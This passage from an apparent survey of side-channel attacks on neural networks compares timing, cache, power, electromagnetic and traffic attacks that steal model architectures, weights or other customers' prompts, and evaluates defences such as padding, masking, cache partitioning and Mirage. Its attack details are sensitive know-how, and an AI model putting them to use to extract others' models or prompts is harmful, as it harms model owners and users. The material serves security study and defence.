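However, Hu and colleagues used Nvidia's profiling tool to produce the data a tap would collect, instead of building a tap, so the accuracy they report is for clean measurements. When they added random errors of 30% to the read and write volumes, the number of mistakes doubled. Their GPU, a K40, also had its memory in separate chips on the circuit board. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 have the memory in the same package as the processor, where a tap would be much harder to attach.

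### How much the results depend on the platform

The main finding of the SoK ("systematisation of knowledge") by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues is that attacks depend heavily on the hardware. Simple inspection of a trace works on slow processors but often fails on GPUs and FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits), which do many things in parallel. Their table of published attacks includes only four that recovered both the architecture and the weights. These are CSI NN and three attacks on FPGAs, two of which targeted binarised networks, whose weights have only two possible values.

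All the attacks in the survey assume that the attacker has an identical device for profiling and that the target has no protection against side channels. An identical device is easy to get if the product is on sale, but harder if the owner uses rare or custom hardware. How close the match must be varies. Maia and colleagues could profile one GTX 1080 graphics card and attack another in a different computer, but their method worked poorly on an old GTX 960 when they had profiled only newer cards. They also kept the software versions the same, and an update could change the signal.

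Researchers also assume that the target follows common design habits, such as square kernels with an odd side length. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues tested this assumption on a commercial FPGA accelerator with 224 × 224 images. A 1 × 4 kernel and a 2 × 2 kernel produced very similar traces, as expected, since their multiplication counts (198,016 and 198,916) differ by less than 0.5%. An attacker who considered only square kernels could easily mistake the 1 × 4 kernel for the 2 × 2 one. But the traces differed slightly in length, so an attacker who had profiled both shapes could tell them apart.

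### Recovering weights from GPUs

Parallel hardware makes weights harder to recover than architecture, because the signal from each multiplication mixes with those from many others. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier FPGA attack that worked for filters with one input and one output channel but became more complicated with two channels.

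Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture. Their method predicts the running total after each multiplication in a convolution, and each total depends on one new weight. Recording the traces took ten days on a Jetson Nano, and the analysis then took six minutes per weight. They attacked EfficientNetB0, which has about 5.3 million weights, so analysing them all at that speed would take 60 years on one machine, or about three weeks on 1,000. The researchers write that this was beyond their means but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

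Deeper layers would take far longer to attack on the newer Jetson Orin Nano, which stored each weight in eight bits. The running totals in those layers depended on four weights at once, so the attacker would have to test 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256 values. Setting three of the four inputs to zero avoids this, but the attacker directly controls only the inputs to the first layer.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) moves the attack to Tensor Cores, the specialised GPU circuits that do most of the computation in current models. It predicts the combined signal from a group of 32 threads that use the same weights, rather than the signal from a single thread. This required far fewer traces, and the attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network.

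They also placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, with a pane of glass in between, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Assuming they already knew seven of the eight weights in a group, they tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They conclude that weights leak at this distance but exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

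| Attack | Chip | What the attack recovered | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Cortex-M3 | Weights of whole small networks | Up to about 50,000 |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters in two layers | Up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 weights in one layer | Up to 3 million |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores | All 288 weights in one layer | About 100,000 to 300,000 on average |
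| *Kraken* | RTX 4090, from one metre | A short list for one weight, with seven others known | 2 million |

Lejla Batina is an author of all three papers in the table, so the evidence on weights comes largely from one research group.

Estimating every weight might not give an attacker a working copy of a large network. An error in one layer changes the attacker's predictions for the next, so errors can grow with depth. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues simulated this by adding random errors to the weights of trained classifiers. To stay above about 78% accuracy, MobileNet needed a correlation of more than 0.9994 between the recovered and true weights, but they estimate that current attacks reach 0.9975 at best. DenseNet-121 tolerated larger errors even though it has many more layers. They consider it unproven that an attack that succeeds on the first layer will succeed on a whole deep network,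 and they cite CSI NN as an example of work that makes this inference, although CSI NN reports the accuracy of complete recovered networks.

### Is physical access necessary to obtain weights?

The 2021 survey that sorts attacks into remote, local and physical suggested that an attacker needs physical access to obtain weights. This still largely holds for side channels. The attacks through caches, energy counters and protected enclaves recovered architecture, and the local attack by Dizani and colleagues found only which weights were zero.

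Attackers who can read a model's numerical outputs can recover some or all of its weights without physical access. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues note that researchers have worked out weights directly from such outputs since 2020. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of each of two commercial models this way, and Shen and colleagues recovered a whole small network. An API provider can obstruct these attacks by limiting queries or the detail of its outputs. A model's owner cannot limit queries to a device that the attacker has bought, and the attacker can still measure the device's electromagnetic (EM) signal even if it displays only a label.

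Nobody has recovered all the weights of a large model through a physical side channel, and every attack on weights in the *SoK* survey either extracts the architecture first or assumes that the attacker knows it. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights. If a company has adapted a public model this way, the attacker can download the rest of the model and needs to recover only the additional weights. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues had this case in mind for their antenna attack, but they did not extract any LoRA weights. They also point out that the attacker cannot choose the numbers that enter a language model's layers, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers. The attacker therefore cannot set inputs to zero, the step that made the attack on the small network feasible.

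## How are the attacks classified, and what does each class require?

Attacks that extract a neural network's architecture differ in where the attacker has to be and what the attacker measures. Surveys often mix these two criteria, so an attack that counts as remote in one survey can count as physical in another. The label matters to a model's owner because a company that never lets outsiders run programs on its servers can ignore some "remote" attacks but not others.

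### Classification by access

*Side channel attacks for architecture extraction of neural networks*, a 2021 survey by Chabanne, Danger, Guiga and Kühne, divides attacks into physical, local and remote, according to the attacker's access to the victim. It separately sorts them by what the attacker wants: the architecture, the weights, or the inputs that other people send to the model. The survey found that most attacks on architecture were local.

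Xie, Cao and colleagues (2022) report in *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* that Chabanne and colleagues also divide the attacks by method into cache, physical access, remote timing and memory access pattern attacks. The example of a remote timing attack is by Duddu and colleagues, in which the attacker has the prediction API and an accurate measurement of inference time.

The label "remote" fits the attacker that Duddu and colleagues assumed better than it fits their experiment, because they took their timings on the machine that ran the networks. Shukla and colleagues also assumed a distant customer but ran everything on one server. Alhazbi and colleagues, however, timed language models from another country. The classes therefore describe the attacker that researchers assumed, whether or not anyone has carried out the attack from that position.

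### Rival schemes

Other surveys name their classes after the part of the system that leaks. *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues) uses three classes: shared resources such as caches, off-chip memory traffic, and physical measurement. It discusses response timing under physical measurement, in the part on electromagnetic attacks, although the attacker it describes only sends queries to the target and averages the response times.

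Zhao and colleagues divide side channels into software and hardware. The software group contains cache attacks, timing, and delays when a GPU switches between programs, and the hardware group contains power and electromagnetic measurements. Memory access patterns appear in both, because a program can observe them through shared resources and a probe can observe them on an accelerator's memory bus. The four classes that Xie and colleagues report overlap in a similar way. Hu and colleagues' attack, which relies on memory and PCIe traffic, counts as physical access, but another attack on an accelerator's memory traffic belongs to the memory access pattern class.

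*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* comes closest to keeping the questions apart, with separate headings for the source of the leak, the attacker's access, the type of hardware, the attacker's goal, and whether the attack is passive or active. But it divides access only into physical and remote. "Remote" covers everything an attacker can do through software, so it groups a distant customer with a program that shares the victim's processor.

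An older scheme, in *Survey of Attacks and Defenses* (2019), classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and level of access rather than by signal. The survey covers networks on devices outside data centres. Goals range from disabling a single device to controlling a whole network of devices, and access ranges from simple API calls to probes on buses or inside a chip.

The table classifies two attacks under five schemes. One attack measures how long a service takes to answer. The other reads a processor's energy counters from a program on the same machine, as in *DeepTheft*. Where a survey does not discuss an attack, the entry is based on the survey's definitions.

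| Scheme | Classes | Timing a service's answers | Reading energy counters from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chabanne and colleagues, by access | Physical, local, remote | Remote | Local |
| The four methods in Xie and colleagues | Cache, physical access, remote timing, memory access pattern | Remote timing | No clear place |
| Liu and colleagues | Resource sharing, off-chip memory traffic, physical measurement | Physical measurement | Physical measurement |
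| Zhao and colleagues | Software, hardware | Software | Hardware |
| *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, by access | Physical, remote | Remote | Remote |

### The two meanings of "remote"

Chabanne and colleagues call an attacker remote if the attacker has no program on the victim's machine and works through the service's ordinary interface. Méndez Real and Salvador call an attack remote when software reads a device's built-in power sensors. They use the word because the attacker never touches the device, whereas the usual power attack needs a probe, but the attacker's program still has to run on the device.

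Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues use "remote" in this second sense in *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*. Their target was a neural network built as a circuit on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. In a cloud that lets several customers share one FPGA, an attacker could place a small circuit on the same chip to monitor the victim's power use. Its time-to-digital converters measure tiny signal delays, which grow when the victim's circuit draws more current because the chip's supply voltage dips. Dubey and colleagues recovered the network's weights this way without physical access to the chip.

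An owner can prevent this attack by refusing to share the chip, but that would not stop a customer who times the answers from another country. In the rest of this section, "remote" has the first meaning, so the attack by Dubey and colleagues is local.

### Position and signal

Classifying the attacker's position and the signal separately removes most of the disagreement between the surveys. Each experiment in this table has one position and at least one signal.

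| Signal | Remote | Local | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Duddu and colleagues (assumed position): the whole answer | Yan and colleagues: the attacker's own memory reads | Batina and colleagues: each activation function |
| Data traffic | Pouryousef and colleagues: encrypted packets | *NVBleed*: the link between two GPUs | Hu and colleagues: memory and PCIe buses |
| Power | – | *DeepTheft*: the processor's energy counters | Gupta and colleagues: an accelerator's power consumption |
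| Electromagnetic field | – | – | Maia and colleagues: the field beside a power cable |

Remote, cache and physical-access attackers can all use timing, so the term "timing attack" does not specify what access the attacker needs. The three positions differ in how finely the attacker can divide the time. If an inference lasts 36 milliseconds, a remote customer gets one timing measurement from it. A cache attacker who checks every 0.7 µs, as Yan and colleagues did, gets about 50,000 readings over the same period and can see individual matrix multiplications begin and end.

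Surveys also use "timing" both for attacks that look for how running time changes with the input and for attacks that look for the part that stays the same. Zhao and colleagues describe timing analysis as comparing running times across different inputs. That fits Shukla and colleagues' attack on max pooling, which revealed what was in a picture. Duddu and colleagues instead averaged over inputs to isolate the constant part.

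Which secrets leak depends on the signal an attacker measures, not only on the attacker's position. Liu and colleagues argue that attacks through shared resources reveal a network's structure but not its weights, because the weights' values usually do not change how the program runs. For example, multiplying by 3 uses the same instructions and memory as multiplying by 5. Power consumption does change with the values, which is why Batina and colleagues could recover weights from electromagnetic traces.

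The rule fails when hardware does less work for zeros. The matrix unit that Dizani and colleagues attacked ran faster when more values were zero, so a local program could work out which weights were zero. Liu and colleagues summarise a similar attack on accelerators that save memory by writing only the non-zero results of the ReLU function. An attacker with a probe on the memory bus can count those results, even if encryption hides their values.

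In the simplest case, one input x reaches one weight w, and the result before ReLU is w × x + b, where b is the filter's bias. The attacker varies x gradually until the number of stored values changes. At that point w × x + b = 0, so w = −b / x. If the change comes at x = 0.5, the weight is −2b. Repeating this for other weights gives each as a multiple of the same unknown bias. A filter in the first layer of the nine-layer classifier has 27 weights and one bias, so the method would reduce 28 unknown numbers to one.

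The same memory traffic reveals the network's structure. Addresses that the chip only reads hold weights, and addresses that it also writes hold the results passed between layers. The size of each block of addresses limits the possible layer sizes, and the running time rules out candidates that would need a different number of multiplications. This attack combines memory traffic and running time from one attacker position, and a single list of classes cannot represent that combination.

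### Four hard cases

*DeepTheft* takes power readings through software and is a local attack when classified by the attacker's position. Classifying by signal instead groups it with attacks that use probes, which gives a wrong idea of what the attacker needs. Zhao and colleagues write that power and electromagnetic analysis "typically require physical proximity to the target device", but the attacker in *DeepTheft* did not need it.

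The attack by Dubey and colleagues also limits the 2021 conclusion of Chabanne and colleagues that physical access seemed necessary to obtain weights. An attacker needs a signal that varies with the numbers in the calculation, which most commonly comes from a probe but can also come from a sensor on a shared chip. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes another power attack on cloud FPGAs that recovered the victim's private inputs without physical access. Both attacks require the victim and the attacker to share one FPGA, and neither shows that a program on an ordinary server could recover the weights of a large model.

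Park and colleagues' attack on an enclave and Hong and colleagues' cache attack are both local, but the enclave attack needs control of the operating system, while the cache attack needs only an ordinary user account. A description of a local attack should therefore include the attacker's privilege. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* divides attacks into two classes and counts even an attacker who runs the whole machine as remote.

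A dishonest cloud provider could use this attack, and Horváth and colleagues also list such a provider as a possible physical attacker. The classes therefore group attacks rather than attackers, and one person may be able to carry out attacks from several classes.

A network eavesdropper, such as an internet provider that records a customer's encrypted traffic, has no program on the server, so the attack is remote. Unlike a customer, the eavesdropper cannot choose the prompts, limit the answer to one token or read the result, and has to wait for someone else to use the model. But it sends no queries that the service could notice.

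The access scale in *Survey of Attacks and Defenses* begins with API calls, so it has no level for someone who cannot call the API. The passive and active labels don't distinguish the customer from the eavesdropper either. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* defines an active attacker as one who interferes with the hardware, for example by disturbing its voltage or clock, so both are passive. For timing attacks on language models, it matters more whether the attacker can choose the inputs, because NightVision, the method of Ellis and colleagues, depends on sending prompts of chosen lengths.

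The term "remote timing attack" also only partly describes eavesdropping. In experiments by Pouryousef and colleagues, an eavesdropper could identify the model more reliably from packet sizes than from timing.

*DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels* (Dai, Guo and Wang, 2024) describes an attacker inside a data centre who targets a model during training instead of inference. Companies often split training across many machines. In a common arrangement, each machine works on different examples and then sends the others its proposed changes to the weights, one number per weight, so the size of the messages depends on the number of weights in each layer.

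This would complement timing. In the nine-layer classifier, layers 2 and 8 need the same number of multiplications, but layer 8 has sixteen times as many weights. At four bytes per number, one machine would send about 37 kilobytes for layer 2 and 590 kilobytes for layer 8.

Training software may rearrange its communication to save time instead of sending one message per layer. Dai and colleagues trace the leak to these optimisations, which produce characteristic patterns of traffic. They combined the patterns with power readings taken by software to greatly reduce the number of possible architectures. They report reconstructing the model's settings with more than 90% accuracy, and the attack still worked while other programs used the memory and the network heavily.

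An ordinary API customer could not carry out the attack, even though it uses network traffic, because customers see only prompts and answers, not the messages between the service's training machines. The attack also needs power readings, which require software on the hardware that does the training. It is therefore closer to a local attack than its use of network traffic suggests. Most schemes put network traffic and power readings in different classes.

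Shared hardware makes it common for a distant attacker to run a local attack. *Security and Confidentiality on Shared Computational Resources* (Bruhns, 2026) argues that heavy sharing increasingly blurs the distinction between local and remote computing. Rented servers, virtual private networks and even web browsers often depend on hardware that other people use. A cache attack that runs in a malicious browser extension is local even if the attacker is on another continent, because the extension takes its measurements on the victim's machine.

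### What each position requires

The next table lists what the attacker needs in each position, with an experiment for every entry. The experiments did not test whether a victim would notice the attacks, so the entries on detection are judgements based on how each attack works.

| Requirement | Remote | Local | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and privilege | Duddu and colleagues: permission to query the model | Hong and colleagues: an ordinary user account. Park and colleagues: control of the operating system | Maia and colleagues: a sensor beside the GPU's power cable. Batina and colleagues: an opened chip |
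| Co-location | Alhazbi and colleagues: none | Yan and colleagues: a program on the same processor, with a shared last-level cache | Maia and colleagues: none |
| Equipment | Alhazbi and colleagues: an ordinary computer | *DeepTheft*: none beyond the program | Maia and colleagues: a $3 sensor. Batina and colleagues: an electromagnetic probe |
| Profiling on matching hardware | Shukla and colleagues: 270 trained networks, on the victim's own server | *DeepTheft*: 10,000 networks, on the same model of machine | Maia and colleagues: 500 networks, on the same model of graphics card |
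| Queries or recordings | Shukla and colleagues: 15 queries. Ellis and colleagues: about 2,400 timed requests, after up to 20 billion to find the width | Hong and colleagues: one run and no queries. Park and colleagues: 50 runs | *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*: one trace. Batina and colleagues: up to 50,000 traces for weights |
| Knowledge of the software | Ellis and colleagues: none, if the attacker can time other models on the same service | Yan and colleagues: the matrix library and its code | Maia and colleagues: the same software versions |
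| Chance of detection | Shukla and colleagues: low. Ellis and colleagues: high | Yan and colleagues: moderate, because the attack disturbs the cache | Maia and colleagues: low, unless someone sees the sensor |
| What the attack recovers | Duddu and colleagues: depth. Shukla and colleagues: a name from a list of 27 | Hong and colleagues: the layer sequence. *DeepTheft*: the sequence and most sizes | Batina and colleagues: layers, neuron counts and weights of small networks |

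The remote attacker needs the least access and learns the least, usually a rough depth or the name of a public network.

A program on the same machine as the victim can recover the layer sequence and most of the sizes, but the attacker has to get code onto that machine and often has to know which library the victim uses. According to Liu and colleagues, the GANRED attack by Liu and Srivastava does not require the attacker and victim to share a library.

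Probes give the most detail, including the weights of small networks, but the attacker needs physical access to the device. Even with a probe, extracting the architecture is a very different problem from extracting the weights. *Like an Open Book?* (2023) reports that reading the architecture from devices such as microcontrollers is relatively simple despite a few difficult cases, and contrasts this with extracting the weights.

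### Costs outside the attack itself

The number of queries is a poor measure of the total work an attack requires, since much of that work can come before or after the queries. Shukla and colleagues sent few queries and *DeepTheft* needed a single trace, but both attacks began with profiling hundreds or thousands of networks. Yan and colleagues did not have to profile known networks, but they had to study the library's code beforehand and would have to train the remaining designs afterwards.

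Profiling is also easier when the attacker can readily get matching hardware. Maia and colleagues could buy the same graphics card, but a customer who times a secret model may not know which chip runs it.

Attacks do not become steadily easier or harder to detect as the attacker gets farther away. An attack that sends fifteen queries looks like ordinary use, but one that sends 20 billion requests would leave a conspicuous record on a customer's account. Cache attacks disturb the processor in ways that software can measure. Liu and colleagues describe CacheShield, which counts the victim's cache misses and processor cycles and raises an alarm when a score based on them crosses a threshold. It would be of little use against the attacker described by Park and colleagues, who controls the operating system it would run on. A sensor outside a cable doesn't change anything that software can count,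 and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes passive attacks generally as stealthy and hard to detect.

### The trade between access and detail

Remote access is easier to get than physical access when a model runs on a company's own servers. The order reverses when the model is inside a product such as a camera, because anyone can buy the camera and attach a probe to it at home, while it may offer no prediction API. Adnan Siraj Rakin similarly writes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that physical attacks are the main threat to embedded devices, while attacks through shared processor parts suit clouds in which customers run their own code. If a company runs a large language model on servers it shares with nobody, an outsider can attack the model only remotely.

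Rakin also argues that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of parameters. He suggests instead training a copy that behaves like the original, starting from coarse facts such as the share of weights that are zero. An attacker could do this with less detailed information and therefore less access.

Xie and colleagues also classify attacks by goal. In accuracy extraction, the copy only has to perform the task well, while in fidelity extraction it has to give the same answers as the target on any input, even when the target is wrong. They class the attack by Duddu and colleagues as accuracy extraction and the one by Batina and colleagues as fidelity extraction.

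This distinction explains how a remote attack can look successful while revealing little about the target's architecture. Duddu and colleagues built substitutes that were nearly as accurate as their targets but had different layers. Recovering the target's actual layer sizes requires a more detailed signal. For a design that is not on any public list, experiments so far have obtained that signal only from the victim's machine or from right next to it.

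## Which defences work against which attacks?

A defence only stops attackers who depend on the signal it hides. A company that delays its answers can mislead a customer who times them, but the delay does not affect a program that watches the processor's cache. Many published defences protect something other than the architecture, such as customers' prompts or the model's weights.

### Hiding the response time

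Adding random delay is the simplest defence against a remote timing attack, but it is weak. Suppose a service adds delays with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, and an attacker wants to detect a 10-millisecond gap between two models. By the sample-size formula, the attacker needs 21 × 50² / 10² = 525 measurements per model, which takes less than a minute per model at ten requests per second.

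Random delays harm honest customers more than the attacker. Delays spread evenly between 0 and 173 milliseconds have a standard deviation of about 50 milliseconds, and they slow answers by an average of 87 milliseconds. Among 100 requests, the shortest delay is typically about 2 milliseconds, so an attacker who keeps only the fastest answers needs far fewer than 525 requests. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (Biton, Misra and colleagues, 2023) concludes that random delays generally have to vary about as much as the running times they are meant to hide.

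Padding holds every answer until a fixed time has passed. To give the nine-layer and thirteen-layer classifiers of Duddu and colleagues the same response time, a service would have to delay the smaller model's answers from 36 to 186 milliseconds, making it about five times slower. Padding mostly adds waiting time, because the processor can work on other requests while a finished answer waits. The fixed time also has to exceed the slowest response on a busy day, or late answers will reveal the larger model.

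Padding is harder for language models because the running time depends on the length of the prompt. If a 16,000-token prompt takes a second and every response is padded to a single fixed time, a one-line question would take a second too. A service could use longer fixed times for longer prompts, but those times must follow a schedule independent of the model's real speed. Otherwise NightVision, the method of Ellis and colleagues, can still estimate depth from how quickly the time grows with prompt length. Adding the same delay to every answer doesn't help, because NightVision subtracts the time for a one-token prompt.

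A service could also lengthen the response times of its secret model. Doubling them would double the depth that NightVision calculates. But if the service also doubled the response times of public models it hosts, an attacker could calibrate on those and correct for the change.

Coarser release means sending answers only at certain moments, and its effect depends on how those moments are chosen. If a service rounds each response time up to the next 100 milliseconds, the classifiers that take 107 and 186 milliseconds both appear to take 200, but the one that takes 36 appears to take 100 and still stands out. If the service instead sends answers at fixed clock ticks 100 milliseconds apart, the average difference between models is unchanged. Requests arrive at random points between ticks, so every model's answers wait an extra 50 milliseconds on average. The ticks act like a random delay with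 a standard deviation of 29 milliseconds, and about 175 measurements per model are enough to detect a 10-millisecond gap.

Services that report processing times can stop doing so with almost no downside, but this may not help much. Gu and colleagues compared how well client-measured and server-reported times distinguished cached prompts from new ones, using average precision, where 1 means perfect separation. For OpenAI's embedding model, average precision was 0.78 with client-measured times and 0.79 with server-reported times. For GPT-4o mini, it was 0.79 and 0.86. Reported times help an attacker more when they separate queueing from processing, as Groq's do.

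Query limits stop only attacks that need many queries. Under a limit of 1,000 requests a day, NightVision's width phase, which makes 20 billion requests, would take about 55,000 years. An attack that needs 2,400 timed requests would take three days, and one that identifies a public image classifier with 15 queries would stay under the limit.

Limiting what each answer contains also makes an attack require more tokens. Ellis and colleagues found that NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the earlier method of Carlini and colleagues to estimate the width within 30%. Withholding the probability of the chosen token too, as Groq does, would stop NightVision's width phase.

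### Hiding differences between inputs

Constant-time code does the same work for every input, so its running time reveals nothing about the data. Shukla and colleagues used this approach to close the leak in PyTorch's max pooling, making the code perform an update for every value. The fix, which they describe as adding two lines to PyTorch, does not change the model's answers.

Before that, they had tried the attack on networks trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that a model reveals little about any single training example. The noise changes the weights but not the pooling code, and the attack was almost as accurate as before.

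| Network | Attack accuracy with original pooling | Attack accuracy with constant-time pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.35% | 12% |
| Trained with differential privacy | 99.2% | 13.2% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Meta, which developed PyTorch, acknowledged in February 2022 that the issue was valid and said its team might make changes.

*Whispering MLaaS* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2023) claims in a later version that the timing leak also defeats differential privacy's main purpose of hiding whether particular images were in the training data. The evidence in the earlier version is weak. The researchers trained a classifier on the timings of 1,000 images, then continued training the victim's network on those images. The classifier's accuracy on new timings fell from 99.25% to 82.32%, which they took as a sign that the images had been added. But further training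 on any images changes the weights and could change the timings. The accuracy also fell by at least ten percentage points whether the added data contained 10% or 90% of the test images, with no trend in between.

Constant-time code can be far too slow for other tasks. Biton and colleagues studied YOLOv3, a program that finds objects in pictures. Its neural network draws many overlapping boxes around each object, and a second step compares the boxes and keeps the best ones. The network takes the same time for every picture of a given size, but the second step takes longer when there are more boxes. The time therefore reveals how confident the network was, and the researchers could measure it over an HTTP connection.

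They discuss a constant-time version of the second step but did not build one. It would always take as long as the worst case, which can be many minutes or even hours. They suggest instead using a more efficient algorithm with added delays, or a detector that does not need the step.

Neither fix hides the architecture. A constant-time network still takes longer to run if it has more layers. Its running time also varies less between inputs, so an attacker needs fewer measurements to estimate its depth.

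### Hiding prompts and traffic patterns

The simplest way to stop one customer from learning another's prompts through a shared prompt cache is to give each customer a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected this to keep most of the speed benefit, because different customers rarely send prompts with the same long opening. But *Mirage* found that separate caches raised the median time to first token by 44–46% when 500 simulated users sent public prompts to a 14-billion-parameter model. The slowdown depends on how much text customers share, and it is large for services that put the same long instructions before every prompt.

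Separating only the sensitive entries adds less overhead. SafeKV, a cache manager described in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), does this, but it has to recognise which text is sensitive. *Mirage* reports that one attack still succeeded 2.0% of the time against SafeKV on the smallest model tested, compared with 0.5% against fully separate caches.

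*Mirage* keeps one shared cache and monitors for repeated attempts to continue the same opening in different ways, which an attacker has to make to guess the rest of a secret prompt. After the first such attempt, it delays further answers until they are as slow as answers to uncached prompts. It delays the whole stream of tokens by the same amount, because delaying only the first token would let later ones pile up and arrive in a burst. On an eight-billion-parameter model, an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418. Delaying every sensitive request would have increased the time for an ordinary first request to 417 milliseconds. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 92.4% to 0.2%.

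None of these measures hides the architecture, because an attacker can still test the cache with their own prompts. To prevent that, Gu and colleagues suggest turning caching off, or delaying cached answers so that they take as long as uncached ones. Delaying answers still saves the provider computing time, but customers lose the speed. *Mirage* delays answers only for sensitive prompts under attack. Its delays match the model's real speed for each prompt length, so response time still grows with prompt length, and NightVision measures that growth.

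Defending against eavesdroppers on encrypted traffic requires other methods. Pouryousef and colleagues tested two that need no change to the network. Inserting extra instructions before and after each prompt, without changing the task, cut the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature left accuracy between 75.0% and 88.8%, depending on the setting. All of these are far above the 10% expected from guessing.

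Even these reductions may overstate the protection. The classifier had learned from traffic with the original prompts and temperature, and an eavesdropper who also trained it on reworded prompts might regain much of the lost accuracy. Services could also pad packets, send several tokens together or add dummy traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues discuss these defences but did not test them. They argue that a defence has to change packet sizes, timing and bursts together, because each carries some of the same information. Grouping tokens alone is probably not enough. In the experiments of Alhazbi and colleagues, software between Qatar and Sweden seems to have grouped tokens by accident, and their classifier still recognised most of the models.

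### Hiding memory use on a shared machine

Cache partitioning gives each program its own part of the processor's shared cache. This stops Prime+Probe attacks, because the victim's data can no longer push out the attacker's. Partitioning alone may not stop Flush+Reload, because Intel's version, Cache Allocation Technology, limits where a program can place new data but still lets it read data from the whole cache. The operator also has to stop programs from sharing one copy of a library in memory, as most cloud providers already do. Partitioning leaves each program with less cache, so matrix libraries may run more slowly unless they switch to smaller blocks.

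Other shared signals need their own defences. Operators can block access to energy counters, but *DeepTheft* worked about as well when it used the processor's clock frequency instead. A dedicated machine keeps all these signals from other customers, because they cannot run programs next to the model, but the owner pays for the whole server even if the model needs only a quarter of it. It also does not protect against the cloud provider, or against an intruder who manages to run a program on the machine.

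Oblivious memory access goes further by making the program's memory access pattern independent of anything secret. This requires much more computation when the architecture is the secret, because every layer has to look the same. In the nine-layer classifier of Duddu and colleagues, layers 2 and 8 need the same number of multiplications, but a cache attacker can see that their matrices have very different shapes. To look alike, all six convolutional layers would need the largest value of each dimension: 128 filters, 1,152 numbers per filter and 1,024 positions. Each layer would then need 151 million multiplications, for a total of 906 million, about 23 times as many as the real network needs. Hiding the number of layers would also require dummy layers.

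A design with lower overhead would split every layer into identical small blocks and run them without visible pauses. The attacker could then count the blocks but not tell which layer they belong to, and so would learn only the total amount of work, which is roughly what a remote customer learns from the running time.

An enclave alone does not stop timing attacks. Park and colleagues recovered most of a network's architecture from an enclave by timing the network's steps. The program inside the enclave would also have to run in a uniform pattern.

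### Hiding power use and radiation

Masking protects the numbers in a calculation by splitting each one into random parts. For example, a chip that counts from 0 to 255 and then starts again can store 9 as 200 and 65, which add up to 265 and so wrap around to 9. In the next run it might use 30 and 235. An attacker who recovers weights by predicting the power needed to process a 9 finds no match, because the chip never handles a 9 directly. Weighted sums are easy to mask, since the chip can compute the sum on each set of parts separately and then combine the results. Activation functions need special circuits that take up much more space on the chip.

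*MaskedNet* (2019) describes the first masked design for a neural network chip, which masks most of the calculation. For the sign bit, which shows whether a sum is negative, the design instead tries to balance the circuit's power use. The researchers could still detect a power difference for that bit after about 40,000 traces. The same group masked a whole network in *BoMaNet* (2020). *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) reports the overhead of another masked design.

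| Design | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| *MaskedNet* | 7,248 cycles instead of 3,192 | More logic and memory |
| *BoMaNet* | 3.5% longer | 5.9 times the chip area |
| *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* | 3% longer | 5.4 times the logic and 6.8 times the registers |

The area figure for the second design comes from *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023). *MaskedNet* and *BoMaNet* protect binarised networks, so their results are weak evidence of the overhead masking would add on a GPU running a large model.

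Shuffling randomly changes the order of the multiplications in every run. If a neuron has 20 multiplications, the one involving the weight under attack appears at a given moment in the trace in only one run in 20. That makes the correlation about 20 times weaker, so an attacker who looks only at that moment needs about 400 times as many traces. Adding up the signal over all 20 positions reduces this to about 20 times as many. Batina and colleagues identified the activation function from its timing, and shuffling does not prevent this.

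Desynchronisation addresses that gap by making the timing of activation functions harder to analyse. Breier and colleagues tested it on a small ARM processor and found that it greatly reduced the leak. According to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), its overhead was between 2.8% and 11% for a layer with 4,096 neurons. It runs in software, so existing chips can use it.

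Shielding blocks electromagnetic radiation with a conductive cover. Horváth and colleagues list it as a standard defence, along with dual-rail logic, which carries each bit on two wires so that power use is nearly the same for a 0 or a 1. A shield would be most useful against a distant antenna. An attacker who owns the device can remove the shield, much as Batina and colleagues removed a chip's package, and a shield around the chip does not cover the power cable that Maia and colleagues measured.

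Masking and shuffling protect weights much better than architecture, because a masked chip still runs one layer after another and each layer's running time still depends on its size. Hiding the layers takes extra computation, as it does on a shared machine. For example, Gupta and colleagues could tell that a layer had 20 filters because its last burst was weaker than the others. Adding four dummy filters would fill that burst, so the attacker could only narrow the count to between 17 and 24, but the layer would do 20% more arithmetic.

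### Which defences carry over?

The table lists what each defence hides from an attacker in each position. The entries are based on how the defences work, because few researchers have tested one defence against attacks from several positions.

| Defence | Remote timing attack | Local attack | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response time | Running time | Nothing | Nothing |
| Separate prompt caches | Other customers' prompts | Nothing | Nothing |
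| Dedicated machine | Nothing | All signals from other customers' programs | Nothing |
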